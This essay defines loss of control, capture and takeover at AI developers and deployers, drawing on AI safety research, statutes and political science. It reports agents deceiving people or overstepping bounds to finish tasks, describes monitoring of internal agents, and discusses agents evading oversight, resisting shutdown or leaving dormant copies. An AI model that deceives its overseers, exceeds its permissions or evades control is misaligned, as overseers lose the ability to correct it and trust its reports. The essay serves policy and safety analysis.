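# Defining loss of control, change of hands, capture and takeover in AI developers and the organisations that deploy AI

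## AI developers, deployment organisations and the question of who is in control

An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models and decides how to change, use and release them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are well-known examples. A deployment organisation, or deployer, is any public or private body that uses an AI system in its own work, usually one that somebody else built. Both have people whose job is to be in charge, and both now hand part of their work to AI systems.

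Observers use four terms when they doubt that the right people are still in charge. *Loss of control* means that a named person or body no longer has control it used to have, whether or not anyone else has gained it. A *change of hands* means that control of an organisation or a model passes from one person or group to another, lawfully or not. *Capture* means that an interested party steers an organisation away from the purpose it has a duty to serve, while the organisation's leaders and rules stay in place. A *takeover* means that a party with no right to control an organisation gains control of it, and those who had that right cannot readily regain control.

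Each of these working descriptions leaves something open. For example, a chief executive who ignores one board vote has hardly taken over the company, but one who ignores every vote for a year perhaps has. A definition that outsiders can check needs a threshold between these two cases.

### Models, weights and agents

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a developer first builds a large computer, then uses it to train a model to predict a very large amount of data, and then uses other techniques to bring out the abilities it wants. New abilities come with better prediction, but *Perplexity and Intelligence* concedes that nobody could be sure beforehand that they would appear when they did. A developer therefore commits to training a model without knowing exactly what it will be able to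 do, and is less sure of the result than an engineer who builds a machine from a drawing.

Training produces a long list of numbers, the *weights*. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing hardware can run the model and alter it by training it further. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer loses only exclusive possession. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses "AI system" to mean the weights together with their surroundings, such as the databases the model can search and the standing instructions it receives, because these strongly affect what it can do. Two organisations with identical weights can therefore have systems that behave quite differently.

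An *agent* is a model set up to take many actions towards a task with little human input. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an example. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a little text about the problem and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting after another, found the one that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Many agents can run on the same weights at once, so the number of agents is the number of running copies and is a poor guide to how many different models a company has.

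A model is *misaligned* when it pursues aims other than those its developer or user intended. Misalignment can be quite ordinary. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, studied the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power.

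Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. Staff who notice a misaligned model, stop it and retrain it have kept control of it. If a thief runs a stolen model on their own computer and it does exactly what they tell it, the developer has lost control of the model, even though it may be aligned with the thief.

### Use inside the company that built the model

A developer can use a model before anyone outside has seen it. Stix and colleagues call this internal deployment and define it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The practice has continued. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, an account of a METR investigation that came out on 5 November 2026, lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and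 October of that year, and attributes much of the company's recent speed to such models.

Internal use matters for questions of control because an internal model may work under looser limits. Developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and which they never release to the public. An internal model may also have more direct access to the company's systems. Stix and colleagues sort the possible permissions into three kinds: reading (the company's code, research and security arrangements), writing (the code that will train the next model) and executing (putting that code into service without waiting for an engineer). They thought it plausible that future internal systems would hold several of these permissions at once, and might even be able to alter their own weights or the mechanisms that oversee them. In 2025 they had no public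 evidence of what permissions internal systems had, so this part of their study is informed conjecture.

Two self-reported figures from Anthropic in 2026 suggest how much of a developer's work agents now do. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that at the "leads" level, an AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. The only higher level is full autonomy, which Anthropic did not claim for any of the work it measured.

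Outsiders have some reason to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic itself warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and it compiled the 26 per cent figure from its own work records, including Slack messages. METR (2026) has previously criticised the company's internal evidence, in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It judged that a survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

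The direction of the trend has better support than its exact size, since METR's own inquiry at the four developers also found agents doing significant engineering work. But outside assessments also depend on what the company discloses. Anthropic redacted a good deal of the November report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

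Doing a share of the work does not mean having a share of control. A clerk who drafts four-fifths of a minister's letters does not run the ministry, as long as the minister reads them and can refuse to sign. But Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. A company in a hurry will then be tempted to review less.

### The parts of a developer and of a deployer

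Most developers are companies. Their owners put in money and usually vote on who sits on the board. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Executives turn those decisions into plans and budgets. Staff carry out the plans, and some of them have access that no director has, such as the passwords to the machines that store the weights. Agents act through the company's computing systems, which include data centres, code, access permissions and access logs.

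A board's decision to withdraw a model takes effect only after it is recorded in the minutes, an executive gives the order, and an engineer changes a setting. At each step, a person or program can fail to pass the decision on.

Software already does most of the lower-level monitoring. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor screens every action by agents on the main internal platform before it takes effect, and a second system reviews the records afterwards. Mint reports that the second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of them reach a human. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but it means that what executives know about their agents depends on what the software selects for people to see. Stix and colleagues wanted developers to set up a new technical team to monitor internal use of AI and a new oversight board to make decisions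 about it, which suggests that they did not expect an ordinary company board to manage this alone.

A deployer has its own leaders, rules and staff, but it usually doesn't have the model's weights. It sends requests over a network to a model on the developer's machines, so it depends on the developer in several ways. The developer decides who gets access. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. The developer also issues updates, so a system that a hospital or ministry relies on may start to behave differently even though nobody there decided to change it. A contract sets out what the deployer may do with the model, how much notice it gets of changes, and whether it may see the logs when something goes wrong.

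Deployers depend less on a developer that publishes its model's weights. The same PYMNTS report mentions that Baidu, the Chinese technology company, released the weights of a new model. A deployer with suitable hardware and engineers can run such a model itself and keep it unchanged for as long as it likes, but it then has to secure and repair the model.

### What "the company lost control" can mean

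A company has many parts, so a statement about "the company" can be true of one part and false of the rest. *The Indian Express* wrote of Anthropic that "human researchers remain in control of the process". In context, this means that people direct the research and use the models largely as assistants. That could be true even if the researchers couldn't stop every copy of a model when they had to, or if the board couldn't direct the researchers.

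"The company lost control" can also mean several things. It may mean that staff cannot stop a model. They revoke its permissions and shut down its machines, but copies keep running somewhere they cannot reach. The hacking incidents of 2026, in which autonomous agents attacked real targets, have made this the most familiar sense. The sentence may also mean that the board cannot remove the chief executive. The directors vote for removal, but the executive stays in the office, keeps the passwords and goes on giving orders that staff follow, while every model works as it should. Or it may mean that a thief has the weights. Stix and colleagues name foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors among those who might want them. In this case the board still governs and staff can stop every copy the company owns, but the thief controls the stolen copy.

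These events call for very different remedies. Engineers may be able to stop a runaway model by cutting off its machines, but dealing with a defiant executive takes shareholders and a court. Neither engineers nor judges can ensure that a thief keeps no copy of a stolen file. If a law or a supply contract attaches duties to "loss of control" without saying which event it means, a company can truthfully report that it is in full control in one sense when it has lost control in another.

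A definition avoids this if it answers five questions.

| Question | Staff cannot stop a model | The board cannot remove the chief executive | A thief has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of what? | The running copies of a model | The organisation | Who can run and alter the model |
| Lost by whom? | The staff, and everyone who relies on them | The board | The developer as a whole |
| Gained by whom, if anyone? | Perhaps nobody | The chief executive | The thief |
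| By what right? | None | A right that has ended | None |
| Can it be recovered? | Yes, if staff can find and cut off the copies | Yes, if a court's order takes effect | Hardly, once copies spread |

The second row needs care because a person or body can lose only an ability it once had. A board that never had the means to switch off a model has not lost that means when an agent misbehaves, though it may have been negligent all along. A claim of loss therefore needs to specify a date when the named person or body could do the thing in question.

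Loss of control differs from the other three notions because it can leave nobody in control, hence the "perhaps nobody" in the third row. A car whose brakes fail is out of its driver's control without being in anyone else's, and the same can be true of a model. A change of hands, a capture and a takeover all require a person or system to gain control.

Observation alone cannot settle whether someone has the right to control an organisation. If someone takes over a company, replaces its executives and changes the passwords, the events would look much the same after a lawful sale as after a fraud. Only by examining the documents and the law behind them can we distinguish the two.

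Control can be more or less recoverable, depending on who tries to recover it, how hard and for how long. Losing access to a data centre for an hour is an outage, but losing it for a year despite every attempt to regain it is much more serious. A definition therefore needs to specify how much time and effort count as "readily".

### An invented developer and an invented agency

A fictional AI developer has a board of seven, and four votes are enough to dismiss the chief executive. It employs 2,000 people and runs 30,000 agents. The number of agents, at least, is realistic. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The fictional developer's agents write and test most of the code, start training runs and handle routine requests for access to data, while people set the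 goals and approve releases.

One of the developer's customers is a public benefits agency. The model reads each claim and drafts a decision, which an official signs. The agency has no copy of the weights. Its contract allows the developer to update the model on thirty days' notice.

One week the agency's officials notice that the model proposes refusing 30 claims in every 100, up from 20. The cause may be a routine update that was properly approved and announced. But the chief executive could also have pushed the update through after the board voted against it, or an insurer that stood to gain from lower public spending could have won over the team in charge of the model. Some of the 30,000 agents could even have changed the model without any person's approval. The officials would see the same thing on their screens in each case. To tell the cases apart, the agency would need the developer's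 records of who or what made the change and under which rule. It would also need to know whether anyone at the developer can still restore the old version.

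## Control and loss of control over an AI system

Someone at the fictional developer may still be able to restore the old version of the benefits model. It seems natural to call that ability control, but writers on AI rarely define the word. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even authors who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is or what people lose. They define being in control as being able to choose plausible goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a range of states any of which would satisfy them, and it is plausible if it is within reach but would not come about by itself.

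Under these qualifications, nobody can control whether they travel faster than light, which is impossible, or whether they win the lottery honestly, which is possible but cannot be done reliably. People do not control the sunrise either, although they want it and get it every day, because the sun would rise whatever they did.

### Who sets the goal and what pursues it

Chin and colleagues call whoever sets a goal the *entity*, and whatever the entity uses to reach it the *system*. If an office manager wants to keep the building within two degrees of 20°C, the manager is the entity, and the thermostat and heater are the system. The division is usually less clear. A delivery company is an entity whose system includes its drivers, but each driver is also an entity with their own goals, some unrelated to deliveries.

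An AI agent can also be both an entity and part of the system through which a developer gets its work done. Chin and colleagues would treat an agent as an entity once its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, and they see no need to settle whether it is conscious. A developer's relation to its agents may then be more like a company's relation to its drivers than a manager's relation to a thermostat.

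They also express the definition in notation. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" if *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. A "yes" means a high chance of success, not a guarantee. An entity is in control of a goal *g* if it has available some system *s* for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = "yes". An entity can therefore be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is a step towards the other. Saying only that a company "is in control" leaves the goal unspecified.

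Control over an AI system is control where the goal *g* is to direct the system, to change it, or to stop it. A named person or body has lost control over the system if it had a reliable means to one of these goals on an earlier date and no longer has any. Chin and colleagues use a broader notion, and think humanity could keep control of what it cares about, such as its food supply, without direct control over AI systems. But the narrower notion is more common in laws and company policies, and it is easier to check.

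### How a delivery company can lose control

According to Chin and colleagues, an entity is in control only if it can set and reset goals, its system has a working control loop, the system has enough variety of response, and the goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with the entity's. Their recurring example is a delivery company that wants its parcels to arrive on time and at a reasonable cost.

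The company has to set goals and change them. If bad weather closes a road, it can reroute the parcels, delay them or cancel the delivery. If its managers can't agree on any of these, they have lost the ability to set a goal in this area, though they may run the rest of the business well. If they keep sending trucks to the closed road, they have a goal but can't change it. Either failure can affect the company's larger goals, since it could lose the customer by refusing to change a route.

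A *control loop* consists of sensing, decision-making and intervention, repeated until the system reaches its goal. It can break at any of these points. A driver who has forgotten his glasses can see other vehicles but misses a child running onto the road. If he is drunk, he may see an obstacle but not decide to avoid it. If his brakes have failed, he cannot brake, however well he sees or decides.

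The term *requisite variety* comes from W. Ross Ashby's work on cybernetics in the 1950s. It means that a system needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it meets. A parcel company can send another truck if one breaks down, but if an earthquake puts most of its drivers out of action, it has no response that would get the parcels delivered. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater that could cope with a blizzard will still fail if someone has limited its power to save fuel.

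An agent's goals need to align with its controller's only where the two sets of goals affect each other. A delivery company need not care that a driver wants to learn the guitar, as long as he practises after work, but it does care if he drives the truck over the state line and steals the load. In that case the driver's own control loop works perfectly, but the company is no longer in control. A subtler failure occurs if the company pays a bonus for every barcode scanned at the right address. The driver can scan the parcel there, collect the bonus and keep the parcel.

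There is a trade-off between alignment and variety, the range of responses available to an agent. If a company dictates every turn its drivers take, they will obey but won't be able to find another route when a bridge is out. Developers face the same trade-off with AI agents, since each permission they withhold makes an agent safer but less able to deal with the unexpected.

Any of the four failures could prevent the fictional developer from stopping a model. Its executives may be unable to agree to stop it. Its records may omit some copies, or the only engineer with the right password may be on a flight. Staff may be able to shut down only ten copies a minute while the agents start twenty. Or training may have rewarded the agents that carry out shutdowns for keeping jobs running. Only the last of these involves an AI system with the wrong aims, so a developer that looks for loss of control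 only in its models' behaviour will miss the other three.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, hold that a model which robustly pursues what its developers intend will remain controllable, but that developers may also be able to control an unaligned model through sufficient safety measures. On this view, alignment is enough for control but not necessary for it. They disagree with Chin and colleagues less than it seems, because Chin and colleagues require only *sufficient* alignment at the points where goals meet, and count constraints and incentives among the means of securing it. Similarly, a company that can lock its truck remotely can protect a delivery from a dishonest driver without making him honest.

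### Four definitions in law and policy

Public bodies and policy institutes have their own definitions of loss of control, most of them written without first defining control. Four examples show how widely these definitions differ.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) treats loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires companies that provide models to always assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

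The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the science by an international group of experts. Its 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI, whether a single system or several, runs "outside of anyone's control" and people could get control back only at extreme cost, if at all.

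California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines many other terms too, but not "loss of control".

The last definition comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Its paper *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system strays so far from authorised constraints that its human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" undesired and unintended outcomes.

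| Definition | What people lose | Who loses it | Is harm required? | Must recovery be impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | The ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably | People in general | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | Control of one or more general-purpose AI systems | Everyone | Not in the wording | Impossible or extremely costly |
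| State of California, SB 53 | Control of a frontier model, left undefined | Unstated | Yes, death or bodily injury | No |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The ability to prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes | The human operator | Unwanted outcomes, but not necessarily injury | Yes, for the operator |

The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside *anyone's* control, which leaves out a stolen model that the thief controls. California's legislators covered theft in a separate clause on unauthorised access to a model's weights, which again applies only if someone dies or is injured.

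Under SB 53, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify them. The statute requires no such review for "loss of control". A developer must work out for itself whether it has lost control, and it has fifteen days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The closest guidance is the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only where the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over a billion dollars in damage.

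The Institute for Security and Technology has also published its definition in two slightly different wordings. In the report's summary, control is lost when the operator can no longer revert the *outcomes*. In the introduction, it is lost when the operator can no longer revert the *system* to a previous safe state. Suppose the benefits model has wrongly refused 10,000 claims and some of the families have already lost their homes. The developer can restore last month's model in minutes but can't undo the evictions, so the operator has lost control under the summary's wording but not under the introduction's. The introduction's wording is better, because the summary's would count any irreversible accident as loss of control.

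### Severity and persistence

In another report from Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) graded loss of control instead of choosing a single definition. They had found that definitions in the AI literature differed on how capable a system must be, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether they can get it back. They found no common meaning in fields such as aviation, defence and nuclear safety either.

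They measure an event by its *severity*, which is how many people it affects and how badly, and its *persistence*, which is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. From these they derive three grades. A *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction. The line between Deviation and Bounded is the level of economic damage at which parts of the US government treat an event as national.

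The grades are useful for deciding which incidents deserve a minister's attention, but less useful as measurements. Stix and colleagues placed twelve scenarios from the literature on a chart whose axes both run from 0 to 100 on an arbitrary scale. They used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so the chart cannot show very well where the two differ. They also say that none of the boundaries are exact.

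Severity and persistence do not always go together. Uuk and colleagues summarise the scheme as low on both for Deviation, high severity but low persistence for Bounded, and high on both for Strict. That leaves no grade for an event of low severity and high persistence, such as when a model does little harm but nobody can stop it.

### How control goes missing

According to Uuk and colleagues, an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes between *active* and *passive* loss of control. Active loss of control occurs when an AI system circumvents or opposes human oversight, whether through unintended behaviour or because somebody designed it to. Passive loss of control occurs when people hand important decisions to AI systems, because they trust the systems or because their competitors do the same, and the decisions become so complex or opaque that nobody can oversee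 them effectively. The extreme case is gradual disempowerment, in which human influence over whole institutions fades in this way.

The evidence for active loss of control is still of mixed quality. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 recent experiments on eight properties that could lead to it, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated the evidence as a whole "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small. Many of the experiments used artificial set-ups that may not carry over to ordinary use. The two available studies of a model's ability to copy itself and keep running had conflicting results. All the models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating is a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

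Gruetzemacher instead divides loss of control into *adversarial* cases, in which an AI system intentionally seeks to undermine human control, and *accidental* cases, which result from systemic or structural factors. His accidental scenarios include a group of agents that interact too fast for people to intervene, and a society that has depended on AI for so long that it can no longer agree to switch it off.

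The active/passive and adversarial/accidental distinctions overlap only partly. Over-dependence is both passive and accidental. But agents that outpace their supervisors while competing for electricity are accidental in Gruetzemacher's sense, although nobody has given up oversight out of trust or habit. The active/passive distinction depends on whether the loss of control starts with the system or with its overseers. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases by whether there is an opponent, because the remedy depends on it. When there is none, the trouble stops once someone breaks the connection between the interacting systems, so he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange. An adversarial system adapts to each countermeasure and may leave dormant copies of itself behind, so he recommends a planned series of escalating steps, with no relaxation until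 the threat has gone.

The staff on duty may not know whether a loss of control is deliberate or inadvertent. Chin and colleagues mention an incident from December 2025 in which Kiro, an AI agent, deleted and rewrote an entire environment at Amazon Web Services, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. They describe the incident as inadvertent, but an engineer watching the files disappear would have had little basis for saying so. It is safer to record first which ability people lost and when, and to leave the question of intent to an investigation.

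### Three hard cases

Suppose a model allocates beds well across a chain of hospitals. Staff could switch it off two years ago, but so many suppliers have since built it into their machines that nobody could stop it now. Nobody has tried, because nobody wants to. This looks like loss of control under the *Code of Practice*, because people can no longer shut the model down. SB 53 does not apply, because no one has been injured. The definition from the Institute for Security and Technology does not apply either, because the model has never strayed from its authorised constraints. It is unclear whether the case meets the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. Regaining the ability to stop the model would be extremely costly, but it is hard to say that a model operates outside anyone's control while it does what the hospitals tell it.

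The hospitals have kept one kind of control, since they can still direct the model, but have lost another, since they can no longer stop it. They lost the ability to stop it on the day the last workable means of shutdown disappeared, and it would be better to record the loss then than to discover it when someone needs to switch the model off.

In another hospital, a model recommends the wrong doses and injures three patients, and staff shut it down within an hour. This case nearly reverses how the definitions apply. The hospital could stop the model and did, so under the *International AI Safety Report*'s wording nobody lost control. Stix and colleagues would call the event a Deviation. If this was a frontier model, the injuries meet one part of SB 53's test, and whether the developer must report the event depends on the undefined phrase "loss of control". A developer that would prefer not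 to file a report could argue that the quick shutdown proves people were in control throughout. An official could reply that nobody was directing the model properly for an hour.

The official has the better argument, though only about the ability to direct. Chin and colleagues give the example of a truck that skids on a wet road before the driver recovers and arrives safely. The driver still lost control, if only briefly. The length of the loss also matters. An hour is perhaps tolerable for a model that recommends doses, but it could be too long for one that trades shares. Someone has to set the time limit before an incident happens, or each side will choose a convenient figure afterwards.

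The remaining case is a model that ignores instructions harmlessly. For example, its developer tells it to use British spelling, but it keeps writing "color". Staff can still retrain or withdraw it at any time. This is not loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition or SB 53. It isn't under the think tank's definition either, because the operator can still revert the model. The *Code of Practice* is harder to apply, because losing the ability to "direct, modify or shut down" a model can mean losing any one of these abilities or all three. The model in this example is out of control only on the first reading.

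A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would count disobedience as loss of control. Its definition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes any scenario in which an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", among other scenarios. Many chatbots would meet that definition in everyday use. It is more sensible to treat disobedience as evidence of how much control staff have. If a model ignores an instruction about spelling, staff cannot fully direct its spelling, but this is weak evidence about whether they can stop the model. Ignoring an instruction to stop would be stronger evidence that they cannot.

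### A missing ability or a bad outcome

These disagreements stem from a dispute over whether loss of control is a missing ability or a bad outcome. On the first view, people have lost control as soon as they cannot direct, change or stop a system, whatever happens next. On the second, the term applies only once something terrible has happened or has become very hard to avoid.

Safety engineers tend towards the ability view. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe the concern as one in which "humans lose the ability to exert control". The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* likewise says that the core feature of any loss of control, whether local and reversible or systemic and irreversible, is that people can no longer effectively direct or contain what the system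 does. Others have taken the outcome view. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, on the Alignment Forum, reserves the term for existential scenarios in which AI systems gain influence gradually, without any single AI system or coalition gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. Gruetzemacher also restricts himself to catastrophic cases because, he says, they call for a different sort of response.

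The best argument for the outcome view is practical. Governments have limited staff to investigate incidents. If every disobedient model counts as loss of control, reports will pile up and officials will learn to ignore them. Stix and colleagues worry that such false alarms would encourage scepticism about the whole subject. Outcomes such as deaths are also easier to verify than an ability nobody has used, which leaves no trace.

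Harm is a poor guide to whether someone has control of an AI system. A model that helps a criminal plan a murder, exactly as he asked, is under his control throughout, even though someone dies. Conversely, Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without coming to harm. If a building's thermostat breaks, for example, the occupants may be safe because the weather is mild. Under a definition based on outcomes, the thermostat would count as broken only from the first cold night. An AI developer using such a definition would learn that it had lost control only from the damage, which is too late for a definition meant to help prevent it.

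California's legislators seem to have recognised this difficulty. Another critical safety incident under SB 53 occurs when a model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The developer must report the incident if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured.

Even the grades from Apollo Research rest partly on human ability. Persistence, the difficulty of interrupting a harmful course of events, depends on what people can do and what they have prepared. Gruetzemacher argues that good security engineering, such as a physical shutdown for power stations that only humans can operate, can make recovery possible, though very expensive, in a scenario where it would otherwise be impossible.

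The most workable definition treats loss of control as a missing ability and grades it by severity and persistence. Reporting duties can still begin at a chosen grade. A legislature may require reports only of deaths and injuries, but those are reports of *harm from* loss of control, and a developer with no such harm to report may still have lost control. Under this definition, people can tell whether they have the ability only by trying to use it. Developers and their inspectors would therefore have to run drills, which cost money when they shut down a useful model.

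### Whether the goal-based definition is too broad

Chin and colleagues define loss of control very broadly. They count a comatose patient as having lost control, and also a couple whose aims in life have drifted apart. Their AI examples include an Air Canada chatbot that gave discounts against company policy, and an engineering team at the chip company AMD that got worse results from Claude after an update despite putting in the same effort. A critic might reasonably object that a concept covering both an unwanted discount and the end of humanity cannot help anyone decide when to raise the alarm.

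They accept that their definition is broad and that loss-of-control scenarios in their sense "already exist, and have existed for a long time". But they argue that control is always relative to who is in control and at what level. Air Canada, for example, lost control of its discounts but not of its aircraft. Readers can tell a small loss from a large one as long as each claim specifies the entity and the goal.

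The breadth also has an advantage, because it covers losses that narrower definitions miss. Chin and colleagues describe courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Each AI system involved may be doing what its user asked, and that user could switch it off. Even so, the courts can no longer reliably achieve their goal of deciding cases on sound evidence, so they have lost control even though no AI system has gained it. None of the four official definitions would cover this loss.

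A more serious weakness is that the definition leaves "plausible" and "reliable" to context and to whoever sets the goal, which a developer could exploit. Suppose a developer publishes the aim of stopping every copy of a model within an hour, then finds that it cannot. If it changes the aim to stopping most copies within a week, it counts as being in control again. Chin and colleagues treat the ability to reset goals as part of being in control. That is reasonable for a traveller who rebooks a missed flight, but not for an organisation that has to account to others for what it can do. When a regulator or a customer relies on a claim of control, someone other than the organisation being judged must set the goal and the required reliability, or at least both must be on record before the test.

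### Whether developers ever had control to lose

Chin and colleagues report an objection from some critics that people cannot lose control of AI systems because they never had it. The objection has some force, because developers can foresee little of what training will produce. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. If control therefore requires reliable prediction as well as steering, many developers never had it.

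Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whose work Uuk and colleagues build on, makes the argument more precise by distinguishing four types of control. Under *explicit* control, a system follows orders literally. Under *implicit* control, it applies some common sense to them, and under *intention-based* control, it works out what people probably want. Under *delegated* control, it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command. Explicit control cannot be complete, because no system can obey the order "Disobey me". It's also dangerous, because literal obedience produces results that nobody wanted. But the more freedom a developer gives a system to interpret its orders, the less predictable the system becomes. Full control would therefore require a system with no autonomy, which would be unsafe.

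This is a sound argument against *absolute* control, which Chin and colleagues also reject. They use the comparison of a shepherd who cannot say where each sheep will run but can move the whole flock with the help of a dog. It would be strange to deny that he controls the flock, or that he has lost control of it if the dog runs away and the sheep scatter. Similarly, a developer that cannot predict a model's next sentence may still be able to shut down every machine on which the model runs, and it loses a definite form of control if it can no longer do so.

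The objection is correct for abilities that a developer never had, such as a way to recall a model it has released. The *Code of Practice* and the definition from the Institute for Security and Technology both refer to an ability that people *no longer* have, so, read literally, neither covers a model that nobody was ever able to stop. That gives developers a perverse incentive to avoid building controls they might later have to admit losing. A regulator can remove this incentive by asking both which abilities to direct, change and stop the system the developer has today and which it had on the day it deployed the system.

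## Leaders, governing institutions and administrative power

A regulator assessing what control a developer still has over its models also needs to know who within the developer decides how to use that control. Engineers may be able to stop every copy of a model within minutes, but they may need an order from an executive who arrived last week or who kept her post only by changing the rules. Definitions of control over an AI system do not cover such changes, because they happen to the organisation. Political scientists have long described the same kind of change in states.

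A country may get a new president or adopt a new constitution, or its civil service may collapse, and these events often happen separately. When a president loses an election, the constitution stays in force and the tax office works as before. A president can also replace the constitution and stay in office, or keep both office and constitution while officials in half the provinces stop collecting taxes. A scholar who recorded all of these as "a change of government" could not find out how often one leads to another.

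### Authorities, regimes and states

The political scientist David Easton distinguished between the *authorities*, the *regime* and the *political community*. The authorities are the people, at whatever level, who make binding decisions for a society or carry them out. The regime consists of the institutions, rules and norms through which they do so. The political community is the group of people who take part in the same political process, and it changes when, for example, a province secedes. The distinction helps in judging how serious a complaint is. Easton's *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* opens with the claim that the United States was suffering "a crisis of regime". Voters who only want a different president can wait for the next election, but when many voters no longer accept elections as the way to choose a president, there is a crisis of regime.

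Easton's authorities include both the president and the clerk who stamps the tax form, so the term doesn't distinguish between them if the clerks stop obeying the president. *Rethinking State and Regime* (Fishman, 1990) separates the regime, which determines who gets access to political power and how they deal with everyone else, from the state, the usually longer-lived apparatus that polices, administers and taxes. Spain, Portugal and Greece all moved to democracy in the mid-1970s, which encouraged scholars to look for common causes, but Fishman thought this distinction was needed to see important differences between the transitions. In Portugal, army officers, who belonged to the state, overthrew the regime in 1974. In Spain, politicians who had risen under Franco's dictatorship changed the rules themselves after his death in 1975, and the ministries, courts and police largely carried on.

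Easton, in *The Political System Besieged by the State*, resisted the revival of the state as a concept. The term is hard to define, and even Mann (1984), who puts the state at the centre of his theory in *The autonomous power of the state*, calls it "a messy concept". Mann starts from Max Weber's definition, in which a state has its own institutions and personnel, a centre, a territory, and a monopoly of binding rules backed by a monopoly of physical violence.

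Weber also gave great weight to rulers' need for an administrative staff that reliably carries out their orders. In *Economy and Society*, he observed that a well-ordered bureaucracy will work for almost anyone who gains control of it. An occupying army needs to replace only the top officials, and the rest will keep working.

Mann distinguishes two kinds of state power. *Despotic power* is the range of actions that the people at the top can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. *Infrastructural power* is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he wished with any subject, but he had difficulty reaching most of them. A modern democratic government cannot execute people on a whim, but it can tax their income at source and enforce its will almost anywhere within a day.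 Mann identifies four types of state, according to whether each power is high or low.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal (medieval European states) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| High despotic power | Imperial (ancient Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

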